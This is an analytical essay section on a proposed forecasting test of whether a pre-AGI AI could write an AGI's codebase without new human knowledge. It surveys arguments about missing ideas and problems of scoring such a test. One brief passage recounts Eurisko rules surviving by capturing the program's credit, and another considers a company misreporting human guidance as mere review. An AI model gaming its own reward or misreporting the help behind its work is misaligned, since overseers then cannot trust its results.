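A descending sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so a line of machines that each create the next one alone must end too. The paper's title refers to a similar principle in biology, that no line of organisms fertilises itself forever. A creator cannot avoid this limit by picking one of several designs at random, because it would have to know that every candidate was truthful. Two machines might avoid it if each wrote part of the code and hid that part from the other, since neither would know the whole.

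Even if the theorem applied to the test, it would not show that the system writing the code is an AGI. The score measures only one kind of mathematical knowledge, and Alexander grants that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. He also notes that the creation might be faster and more useful than its creator. Although he states the theorem for AGIs, the proof uses only the creator's ability to reason about code and draw logical conclusions. A specialised theorem prover might have that ability, and could even score higher than an AGI, but would still be a pre-AGI system if it were very bad at learning an office job.

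The assumptions also fit trained systems badly, because the one about code fails when a system keeps learning from events its author could not have known about, such as its experience after release. Not knowing the weights in advance is not enough to make it fail. An author writing a codebase like nanochat does not know what weights training will produce. But if it knows the code, the data and every random choice the program will make, it has in principle a complete description of the trained model, and the proof does not require it to run anything.

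The assumption about truthfulness fails more completely. Language models produce falsehoods, and an author that cannot predict what its creation will learn cannot know that all of it will be true. Step 3 then fails, because the list may include programs outside the set. The theorem also assumes that the creator has no outside help, but an AI taking the test may use everything people had published by the fixed date.

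### Chollet and Chiang on self-built intelligence

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. Olsen's summary, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes Chiang as examining the fear that programs will design better versions of themselves without end. Thorstad lists the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among the defenders of the broader idea of a technological singularity. The test asks for much less than endless improvement, so Chollet's and Chiang's arguments are relevant to it only where they deny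 that a machine could make something more capable than itself.

Chollet denies this. Asked whether future AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, he answers "No, no more than any of us can". He argues that no individual could build an AGI from nothing, though civilisation might, using books, computers, mathematics and the work of countless people over a long time. He also rejects the idea of general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concludes that every intelligence is specialised for its own situation. For example, he suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

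MIRI replies that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems, because it has patterns. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this probability of heads:

P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

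After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds, and it can learn any other bias in the same way. But it uses only the number of heads and tails, not their order. If heads and tails strictly alternate, its prediction stays near one half, while a person soon predicts each toss correctly. People are more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed rule.

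This answers Chollet, but it also counts against the circularity argument. If generality comes in degrees, a system that writes an AGI can be fairly general without being as general as the AGI it writes. Yudkowsky says he sees no sharp distinction between Laplace's rule, the Go program AlphaGo Zero and a human being, only learners that can handle wider and wider classes of problems.

Chollet's point about civilisation is a weaker objection to the test than to a lone self-improving machine, because the AI author starts with civilisation's recorded knowledge and tools and can run as many agents as its hardware allows. MIRI also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Yudkowsky uses the match to show that one strong mind can outdo many weaker ones. It also gives reason to doubt that many pre-AGI agents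 would together form a general intelligence, although agents may be able to share information better than people can.

Chiang likewise holds that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of a whole civilisation, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog reply that accepts most of his arguments. He makes a more specific comparison with compilers, which are programs that translate the code people write into instructions for a chip. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces very fast programs, but have only an old, poor compiler to translate it. The translated compiler works correctly but runs slowly. If they then use it to translate its own source code, they get a compiler that produces fast programs and also runs fast. Another round gives the same program, and any further gain requires somebody to think of a better method of translation.

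Chiang's comparison with a compiler shows that a program can work on itself without improving forever. But a compiler stops improving because its job is to preserve the meaning of the code it translates. An AI writing code can change what the code does and keep any change that improves the results, so each round can add information that the last one lacked. The AI would stop improving too if it ran out of useful changes to try or could no longer tell which ones had helped.

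### Game-playing programs and evolution

Programs that play games better than their makers show that a creator can produce something more capable than itself in a given field. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, played far better chess than its programmers. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than the best human players. MIRI cites both programs against the idea that no single system can go further than civilisation has, and asks why building an AGI should be different from playing chess.

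These two programs are not evidence against the circularity argument, however, because people with general minds wrote them and each was good at a narrow task. Testing the argument requires an author that is less general than the program it writes.

Evolution is a better counterexample. Natural selection has no concepts, plans or understanding, yet it produced human beings, so the claim that only general intelligence can produce general intelligence is false. A critic could respond by widening the definition of general intelligence to include evolution. One commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* observed that the essay's definition would also cover the method that adjusts a neural network's weights in training, and called this a weak form of generality, like evolution's. But then nanochat's training loop would also be weakly general, and the rule that only a general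 system can produce an AGI would exclude almost nothing.

Writing code deliberately differs from evolution, which took billions of years and required no designed evaluation, because organisms either reproduced or did not. An AI that imitated evolution by altering programs at random would need enormous computing power and a way to recognise which programs were becoming more general. A deliberate author could avoid most of that work by taking steps that evolution cannot. MIRI points out that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small changes leads easily to them, while human engineers build skyscrapers and cars. But those engineers have general intelligence, and evolution gives no evidence about how much generality an author needs to find such shortcuts.

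## The case that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet

An AI might also fail the test because nobody knows yet what the code of an AGI should do, in which case even perfect programming skill wouldn't be enough. Under the circularity argument, no system short of AGI can ever pass, whereas a missing idea stops the AI only until someone has it. If a researcher published the idea in 2031 and forecasters moved the fixed date to 2032, the same AI might pass easily.

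The argument is that published knowledge is not enough to write an AGI's code and that the AI cannot discover the rest itself. The argument requires both claims because the test allows the AI to make its own discoveries.

### Benson-Tilsen's missing algorithms

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defends both claims. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he predicts that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. We already have some of them, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which nanochat's training loop uses to adjust the model's weights. Benson-Tilsen thinks we lack others, though he doesn't hold this view very strongly and says he has almost no idea how many.

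He expects such ideas to come from a few exceptional thinkers, often in a fixed order, because one insight makes the next possible. That is his answer to people who expect AGI soon because computing power is growing fast. Their reasoning works only if every necessary input is growing, and the number of people doing deep, original work on intelligence has grown much less than the number of chips.

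Benson-Tilsen rejects the argument that AGI could arrive at any time because the old obstacles to it are gone. He replies that a bridge doesn't stand up merely because nothing prevents it from standing. Not seeing an obstacle justifies confidence only when earlier successes can supply the missing details. Animal breeders can manage without understanding genetics because evolution has already given them working animals to choose from. Nobody has built an AGI, so people trying to build one have no working examples to start from.

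*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* also criticises the belief that AGI needs just one more ingredient, such as memory or self-play. A system described as having one of these may have only a weak form of it. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play, and in a loose sense children learn that way too, but their play is far richer than a program's games against a copy of itself.

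Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons why the success of language models is weak evidence that AGI is near. First, when a person talks fluently about an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they could recognise its structures in a new setting and modify them. We can't infer this about a language model, because it learned differently and from vastly more text. Second, a machine's success at a task should also change our view of the task. If a machine writes good essays, it may be more intelligent than we expected, or essays may take less general intelligence than we thought.

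This second reason is sound but easy to misuse. If someone applies it to every success, no success can count against their view, so it matters whether Benson-Tilsen will name something that would count against his.

### Demski's answers

He did so in 2025, in a long written debate with the researcher Abram Demski. Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, listed three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

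- come up, unaided, with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as their own
- do insightful science on their own
- match the language models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

The first two involve what he calls having an idea "originarily", which means arriving at it oneself, even if someone else had it first. A child works out roughly what a chair is and then learns the word, whereas a language model, in his view, takes the concept from people's writing. He considers the child's ability the mark of general intelligence.

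AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026. This is evidence against the prediction about science, at least within mathematics. It is weaker evidence against the prediction about concepts, because people had already stated those problems.

Demski agreed that the models of 2025 were poor at novel tasks and needed far more data than people do, but he saw no fixed limit on their abilities. Early language models imitated human text, so human performance limited them. Developers then added rewards based on human ratings, which raised the limit to whatever people can recognise as good. Later they added problems whose answers a program can check, and a program can check work that no person could have produced.

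Demski also described a possible future system that could draw every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge. He called these conclusions the "deductive closure" of that knowledge and thought they would be a very high ceiling even without creativity. If the design of an AGI lies inside the closure, an AI could in principle pass the test without a new human idea. But it would have to find the design with a limited amount of search, and it may need a new concept to do that. Every provable theorem in mathematics follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, yet some theorems took them centuries and several new concepts to prove.

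Demski cited an experiment as evidence that models can already form concepts. Researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had merely attached a new name to something it already understood. Demski worried that this kind of answer redefines creativity as whatever machines cannot yet do.

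They disagreed most about whether to expect past progress to continue. Demski compared that progress to water rising quickly behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen compared the expectation to seeing a carriage pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented engines. He thought much of AI's recent rise came from absorbing human writing, and that developers were already using that supply fully. Demski replied that what AI had absorbed might lead to a second surge in progress, once AI could gather and apply all the existing research on AI.

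Demski lowered his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50 percent to about 30 percent. He had concluded that it would require one or two more major changes in training, or enough progress from scaling alone before funding ran out around 2028. This is only weak evidence for Benson-Tilsen's view, because Demski says his forecasts depend heavily on whom he has talked to recently.

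### Whether faster coding brings faster ideas

Demski argued in part that AI research has plenty of ideas but too few people to implement them. A professor with a design for a whole artificial mind may need 30 years and several generations of graduate students to build it. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected design and learn quickly from the failures.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that this would speed up the search for AGI but doubted that it would more than double the pace. He argued that most researchers never have a big enough idea, and that a lucky one has a single such idea in a lifetime, after a long struggle, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. He also thought the leading companies were mostly working on other things, so tripling their speed would make little difference.

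In a separate exchange, a programmer told Benson-Tilsen that an AI able to build prototypes of his ideas and run the experiments would make him at least ten times faster, noting that GPT-4 had already helped him write unusual code he could not find online. Benson-Tilsen answered that unusual code is not a new idea about minds, and that models are much worse at correctly implementing truly novel ideas. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so implementation is now a smaller obstacle. That improvement does not settle whether people who can prototype quickly have deeper ideas.

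Even if Demski is right, much of what he describes would fail the test, because he says people remain involved, and any idea they have after the fixed date is new human knowledge. He also suggests that an unoriginal AI might combine every good published idea about AI into one system, and that part could pass. Carmack similarly believes that the old literature already contains forerunners of the missing steps.

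### Deutsch on knowledge about knowledge

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the missing idea belongs to philosophy. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he judged that the field had made no progress in six decades, because researchers misunderstood what thinking is.

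Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing explanations and then criticising them. On this view, observation can expose bad explanations but not produce good ones. For Deutsch, an AGI is a program that creates new explanations, and he thinks nobody can write one without first understanding how new explanations are created.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that no fixed rule separates its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Programmers have improved chess engines since 1948 by confining them more and more tightly to moves likely to win, but an AGI would also have to be able to lose interest in winning or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that developers will have to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. Without that method, little would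 remain of nanochat's training loop, post-training or evaluation code, and an AI engineer would lose the automatic checks it depends on.

Deutsch gives a reason why someone designing an AGI would need a theory of creativity, but he doesn't show that every route to AGI requires one. A training objective can be simple and fixed, as nanochat's is, even if nobody can specify everything the trained system will do. Evolution also had a fixed criterion, reproductive success, and it produced people. Deutsch himself considers evolving AGIs in a simulated world, and his main objection is moral, since the process might cause vast suffering.

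Readers raised other objections in *Creative blocks*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2012 essay. Deutsch denies that minds work by adjusting the probabilities of their ideas, because this can only select among guesses that somebody has already made. One reader replied that the problem is avoided by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every explanation a computer program could express and favours the shorter ones. That is true in principle, but no computer can carry out the method in full. A practical program must find promising explanations without listing them all, which is roughly what Deutsch says we don't know how to do.

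Deutsch is more hopeful about how much is missing. People can create explanations and apes cannot, so he infers that the information needed for this ability lies in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. A single idea might therefore be enough, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". A LessWrong reader pointed out that the mother's body or human culture might supply part of the information. The comparison also starts from a chimpanzee's brain, which nobody knows how to program either.

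Deutsch has kept this position in the era of chatbots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed a test of general intelligence for a future GPT-8. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch's response that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output. This is a higher standard than the usual definition of AGI, which a system could meet without choosing its own tasks.

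### The vocabulary and verifier gaps

In a related argument about current systems, *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) distinguishes between searching for solutions within a frame and changing the frame. A frame includes the concepts a system can use to express a solution and the standard it uses to judge one. People usually supply both. A coding task, for instance, comes with a programming language and a set of tests.

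The "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing a new basic concept and keeping it for later use. Cao and Yang's examples include number, entropy and the gene. They ask us to imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen any mathematics. They assert that no current system would invent the concept of number from such scenes and reuse it, but they report no experiment.

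They also define when a new concept, π, is worth having. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a fixed search budget, or infinity if it finds none. Let L′(f) be the same quantity once π is available, and L(π) the length of π's own definition. The concept must then satisfy

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f),

where both sums cover a whole family of tasks. It must also make some tasks solvable that were out of reach before.

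Suppose a 50-line function shortens each of ten programs from 100 lines to 60. The total, including the function, falls from 1,000 lines to 650, so the function is worth keeping. With only one program, the total would rise from 100 lines to 110.

However, the definition breaks down if any task was unsolvable before, because the right-hand side is then infinite. The inequality holds for any π, however long, that makes every task solvable, and fails for any π that leaves even one unsolvable. Summing only over tasks that were solvable both before and after would fix this. The underlying idea survives, and it explains why Demski's deductive closure overstates what can be found, because a design can follow from what we know and still be too far away for any feasible search to reach.

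The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging a new concept before its benefits appear. Cao and Yang distinguish this from a delay in getting results. A drug trial may take years, but people know from the start what a successful drug would do. Much of the value of a concept such as entropy lay in theories and machines that nobody could have described without it, so no earlier test could have measured that value.

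An AI that sets its own standards may also cheat. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for deciding which rules were useful. Some rules survived by capturing the credit the program awarded. Its predecessor, AM, seemed to discover mathematical concepts, but its creator later acknowledged that much of this came from how he had encoded the problem. In that encoding, random changes to AM's small programs often produced meaningful mathematics.

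Cao and Yang sort AI systems into four levels:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Answers within a fixed frame, with no loop for improving its answers | An ordinary chatbot |
| L1 | Improves its answers repeatedly against a fixed check | AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms |
| L2 | Adds some concepts of its own, while people supply the tasks and the scoring | DreamCoder, which builds a library of reusable functions |
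| L3 | Invents concepts and revises its own standards | None |

They put most of AI's celebrated discoveries at L0 and L1, and argue that larger models, more data and longer searches do not necessarily bring a system closer to L3. They mention one partial exception, the 2026 Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the verifier changes alongside the program it evaluates.

The AI taking the test may not need to be at L3. If the published literature contains every concept an AGI needs, an L1 system with a reliable way to score general intelligence could find the right combination. Goertzel's group tried and failed to devise simple tests of general intelligence, so a reliable score may be harder to obtain than the concepts.

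Cao and Yang think a system hardly counts as generally intelligent unless it can innovate, so an AGI's code would have to describe an L3 system. They suggest rewarding useful new concepts, training on records of how people invented old ones, and storing a system's own inventions for reuse. These are research directions, too vague to turn directly into code. They call one of their central equations "schematic rather than algorithmic" and present the whole framework as a diagnosis that still needs experiments.

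### Four abilities that critics find missing

Some critics list particular abilities, which are easier to check than a claim about creativity. AI has made uneven progress on them.

**Continual learning** means continuing to learn after release. A commenter on the 2025 debate argued that this and long-term memory were almost the only things language models lacked. People build a large insight out of small ones over months, whereas a model with fixed weights loses each small insight when the conversation ends. In 2026 Cao and Yang made the same complaint and outlined a remedy, which clarifies the requirement but does not meet it. Under their proposal, a system would save a new concept, test it on later tasks, and eventually train it into the weights if it kept proving useful.

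**Data efficiency** is the ability to learn a lot from little data. Demski changed his mind about it because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. The researchers matched GPT-2 by adjusting the models' design and training on the same text more times. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 was far weaker than the models of 2025. Demski answered that the projects had small budgets. The 2026 advances in coding and mathematics do not settle this, because they do not show how little data the models could have learned those skills from.

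**Generalisation**, the ability to apply knowledge to unfamiliar cases, has improved the most visibly. In 2025 Demski found that models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic mistakes when he changed the question, and that their proofs often assumed what they were meant to prove. The best systems have since overcome the second problem by using computer-checked proofs. Demski also noted that people did much better than machines on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, but by November 2026 the best model could solve nearly all of the second edition. However, Benson-Tilsen had warned against relying on such tests. Benchmark tasks are usually short, similar to one another and easy to score, unlike the work of inventing a new theory.

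**Hierarchical planning** means dividing a distant goal into smaller goals, and those into steps. Cole Wyeth, another commenter on the debate, thought AI's poor performance on long tasks was a stronger objection than its lack of originality. Anthropic's Claude had run a small vending business worse than a high-school student would, and models struggled to finish a Pokémon game. Wyeth said he would change his mind if AI could handle realistic software tasks that take a person more than 8 to 16 hours. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they more or less meet his condition. Benson-Tilsen had never relied on this objection, and expected further training to fix much of the problem.

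Progress on such a list may be a poor measure of how much is left. During a live discussion between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, an attendee named Mateusz compared it to whack-a-mole, where a new mole pops up each time the player hits one. If the failures share a deeper cause, fixing them one at a time may never remove it. Demski replied that AI developers can keep trying for as long as they like. But under the test they have to stop on the fixed date, and after that the AI must find and fix the remaining failures alone.

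### Byrnes and the wait for a new paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes says he thinks the deeper cause is the kind of algorithm. He predicts that a very different "brain-like AGI", rather than language models, will grow into superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them grant that the algorithms might change, he says, but answer every other question as if they won't. Byrnes also doubts that anyone could turn the post-training of language models into real continual learning.

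Byrnes's view implies that language models are a poor blueprint for an AGI, but a language model might still be able to write an AGI's code, since an author need not resemble what it writes. His argument therefore counts against this possibility only if the brain's method is still unknown and a language model could not work it out from published neuroscience and computer science.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people shouldn't take comfort in the need for a new approach. Past approaches took years to mature mainly because researchers had to build up computing power, which the companies now have. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a leading company could soon use it to train a model the size of a human brain. The essay adds that companies have little reason to look for a replacement while larger language models keep getting better.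 The point about computing power is a good reason not to assume that a missing idea means a long delay. But someone still has to invent the paradigm, and the AI would have to do that itself to pass the test.

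## The objection that the test cannot be scored as worded

Suppose an AI invented a missing paradigm and wrote a codebase around it. Judges would still have to agree that the AI was not already an AGI, that the codebase produces one, and that no person had supplied the idea. Careful judges could disagree on all three, because each condition has more than one reasonable reading. Until someone specifies which readings apply, forecasters who give the same odds may be predicting different things.

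### Which systems already count as AGI

The test excludes any author that is itself an AGI, so a judge has to know which systems are AGIs. People disagreed about that throughout 2026. Around the start of the year, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least that it met OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra noted that the model could not run a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

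In February, the blog post *AGI is Here* concluded that AGI had arrived, judging two newer models by what its writer would have required of an AGI in 2018, such as novel reasoning and planning. Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that current AI does not meet the most prominent definitions of AGI, because it beats people at some cognitive tasks but is worse than almost everyone at others.

By September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman was claiming that the company's Astra model had begun "the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes two sceptics. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definition of AGI because deciding which work is "economically valuable" requires a value judgement.

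This dispute could change the verdict on a real case. If Opus 4.5 had written a codebase that produced an undoubted AGI, Cotra could have scored it as a pass, but Ball would have had to say that Opus 4.5 was already an AGI, so the result didn't count.

The definition of AGI also changes how hard the task is. Under a loose definition that counts Opus 4.5 as an AGI, people already know how to write the code for one, because Anthropic's staff did it, and a weaker model could pass by reproducing their design. A demanding definition lets stronger systems take the test but gives them something much harder to write. In the worst case, a company could call its model pre-AGI under the demanding definition, have it write something very like itself, and then call the result an AGI under the loose one.

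Cotra would rather forecast a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. If every person suddenly died, these AI systems and their machines could keep copying themselves indefinitely. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into chips and construct buildings to house the chips. In January 2026 Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Cotra guesses that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy, and a good milestone should expose such disagreements.

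Self-sufficiency is much clearer than AGI but fits the test badly, because it depends on what people let AI run as well as on what AI can do. A system that could do any intellectual job would still fall short if people kept control of the power stations, so it could enter the test as a "pre-AGI" author despite being general in the usual sense. A codebase alone could not meet the standard either, because self-sufficiency also requires physical work such as mining quartz. The milestone's boundary is also unclear. Cotra expects a period in which people still do occasional tasks across the AI industry and nobody knows how replaceable they are. But its method of describing what the system must be able to bring about is worth copying, because readers interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently.

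### What counts as writing the code

The forecasting site Metaculus has run a question similar to the test. Forecasters predict when an AI will be able to build a general-purpose programming system that could then write a deep-learning speech transcriber from scratch. In the comments, some argued that existing AI already met the condition.

They had a good case. Anyone can download large collections of recorded speech, and a standard training script has fewer than a hundred lines, which any modern coding model can write. The extra layer, in which an AI builds the programming system, uses the same method with different data. It costs far more to run but is not much harder to write. The result would be a mediocre copy of existing designs.

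According to the question's background text, an AI able to design systems to a specification could presumably also design upgrades to itself, which would set off recursive self-improvement. One critic of the question replied that this does not follow, because building what a specification describes is a different skill from working out what a better system would be. A coding model can easily invent a new architecture that runs but performs badly. The critic suspected that some forecasters took "from scratch" to mean that the AI must devise the architecture, while others thought it only had to write the program.

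The AGI test has the same ambiguity. An AI given a full specification of an AGI would only have to translate it into code, as it might rebuild nanochat from a good description. Nobody has such a specification, so on the more demanding reading the AI has to find one itself. Forecasters need that reading to learn whether ideas are missing.

For an older Metaculus question, *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016), the median answer from 170 forecasters was November 2026, and the earliest quarter of the forecast range ended in March 2023. Metaculus resolved it as of July 2021, when AI could write short functions but could not take over a software project. The early date fits two explanations: progress may have been faster than the forecasters expected, or the criterion may have been easier than the title suggests.

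"Complete" is ambiguous as well. Agents told to merge published papers, like those Goertzel heard about at AGI-26, can return a large program that runs after some debugging. If a codebase is complete once it runs from end to end, somebody may already have met that part of the test. But whether the program is an AGI's codebase depends on what the trained system can do, and a judge can't determine that by reading the code, only by training and testing the system. In Goertzel's view, even a mathematical proof that a component works does not guarantee that it will work at scale.

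### Memorised and lucky answers

A machine could also satisfy the wording in a way that nobody intends. A language model's weights can store long texts, so if a program for an AGI is possible, even one that no person has thought of, some setting of the weights would make a model print it on request. A model that could do nothing else would not be an AGI, but it would produce the complete code without anyone adding knowledge after the date. When someone raised this case in an online discussion, the other participant agreed that such weights are possible but had assumed that the question excluded them.

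The same discussion included a cruder version, in which a random number generator feeds a compiler and happens to produce an AGI. If the program has about 30,000 lines, as Carmack estimated, with 40 characters per line and 100 possible symbols for each character, the chance of generating one particular program is one in 10 to the power of 2.4 million. Many different programs might work, but not nearly enough to make random generation a practical method.

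These cases show that the test has to be about a system that someone has actually trained, by a method that did not require knowing the answer in advance. If any possible AI counted, the answer to "could an AI write it?" would be yes as long as an AGI program is possible at all, and we would learn nothing about when one will arrive.

A less extreme form of memorisation could still mislead judges. Suppose a researcher secretly designed an AGI before the fixed date and the design ended up in a model's training data. If the model recited it, existing human knowledge would have been enough, but the recital would not show that machines can do the remaining engineering, which a forecaster also wants to know.

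Goertzel suggests two checks for AI tests in general that would help here. Testers can plant problems whose answers are online and watch for suspiciously perfect recall, or they can restate a problem in a way that should not affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. For a codebase, a judge could ask for a version that runs on different chips or in half the memory. A system that worked out the design should be able to adapt it, but one that recited the code from memory would probably struggle.

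### How people add knowledge without writing code

Most real disputes would be about human help, because people can add knowledge to an AI in several ways, some of which are easy to overlook.

The test allows training data from before the cutoff date. But companies keep training their models, and they pay experts to write new examples and grade answers. If the weights of the AI writing the code change every month because of this work, people are supplying new knowledge, even if nobody mentions AGI.

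The prompt "Build an AGI" states only the goal, while a fifty-page design may include the missing idea. A reading list falls in between. Choosing 25 papers from a million takes about 415 bits of information, roughly what a computer uses to store a 52-character sentence. Yet the right list might save years of work, so judges cannot measure a person's contribution by its length.

The system has to be given an overall goal, and the test includes one. But giving the system smaller goals after the date, such as telling it to work on memory before planning, would break the ban.

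Reviewers who only approve or reject an AI's work can still choose its design. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the set of options, so 20 answers are enough to pick one design out of about a million (2²⁰). A company could truthfully report that its AI wrote every line and that people "only reviewed" the work, even though the reviewers had chosen the architecture.

A ban on new *human* knowledge permits experiments that the AI runs itself, because no person tells it the results. A rule limiting the AI to what people already know would exclude those experiments and make failure nearly certain, because AI development relies on experiments.

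### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Even people acting in good faith may be unable to tell where an idea came from. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had autonomously found an enzyme system beside an array of repeated DNA. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, also first drew attention as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA.

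About 950 agents searched for 21 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. Some biologists thought "discovery" was too strong a word. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that the agents flagged an uncatalogued pattern around a known enzyme. It cites a biologist's widely shared post, which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is learning what the cluster does.

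Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection. He said Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt's CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). His team had studied the enzyme system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for three, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). If those conversations had entered Claude's training data, the agents might have been repeating a human idea.

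Anthropic denied this. In a New York Times story, also published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He told CNN the more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

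Anthropic says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". That could describe an instruction to look for anything unusual, or an instruction to look at one family of enzymes, and choosing that family might be most of the discovery. Everyone's account also fits an innocent explanation, that two groups looked at the same part of nature and saw the same pattern. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need the training data and every instruction the agents received. This was a fairly easy case to judge, with a single finding only days old and all the witnesses available. An AGI codebase would be harder because it would combine thousands of ideas.

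A judge of the test would not have to trace them all. Mestre's findings were human knowledge before the agents began their search, whether or not he had published them. If an AI passed the test using an unpublished idea it had absorbed before the fixed date, existing knowledge would still have been enough. Guidance that people give after that date would break the ban, so the judge needs a full record of what people tell the system from then on. That record is much easier to keep than a history of every idea in the training data.

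### A stricter version of the test

Most of these ambiguities go away if organisers settle the rules in advance. A version that judges could score might work like this:

1. On the fixed date, the organisers save the author's weights and a library of papers and public code, then disconnect both from the internet. Nobody commissions new training data afterwards.
2. The organisers announce how much computing power the author may use for its experiments and how much the final training run may use. With no limit, even blind search would be a valid strategy.
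3. Staff may repair the hardware and keep the power on. A public log records anything else they tell the system, including one-word approvals, and any entry that helps with the work turns the attempt into an assisted run, which does not count as a pass.
4. The author and the system it creates face the same set of tests for general intelligence. The author must fall clearly below a stated threshold and its creation must clearly reach it.
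5. People with no stake in the result write fresh test questions after the code is final, and they score it once. If the author could resubmit after each failure, the scores would become another source of guidance.

The fourth rule also covers a chain of systems that each write a slightly better successor. Every successor takes the tests before it writes any code. The first to reach the threshold ends the run, and the system that wrote it counts as the author. This clearly answers the circularity argument in borderline cases, though the organisers still chose the threshold.

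The organisers would also have to choose a definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, offers one. Another definition might lead to the opposite verdict on the same system, but forecasters would at least know which definition their forecasts would be judged by.

Goertzel has useful advice on the tests, although he designed his own for a project that people would continue to guide. Before trusting a test, he would try it on three kinds of program: agents that act at random, narrow systems tuned to the task, and solvers that can see the hidden answers. The random agents should do badly, the narrow systems should differ from one another, and the best solvers should succeed reliably. He would also give copies of a system the same series of experiences and measure how quickly they learn and how much they forget. His scoring gives a system's weakest abilities at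 least as much weight as its average, so strength in mathematics could not make up for an inability to learn office work.

Goertzel also wants to count the minutes of human help. Minutes alone would be a poor measure because a person can give 20 well-chosen approvals in under a minute, so the log has to record what people said.

Even if a test of this kind is well run, the organisers can confirm a pass only by training an AGI and switching it on. That is too late for forecasters, who need a result before AGI arrives. If AGI is dangerous, building one just to score the test would also be reckless.

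### Rehearsals with an old knowledge date

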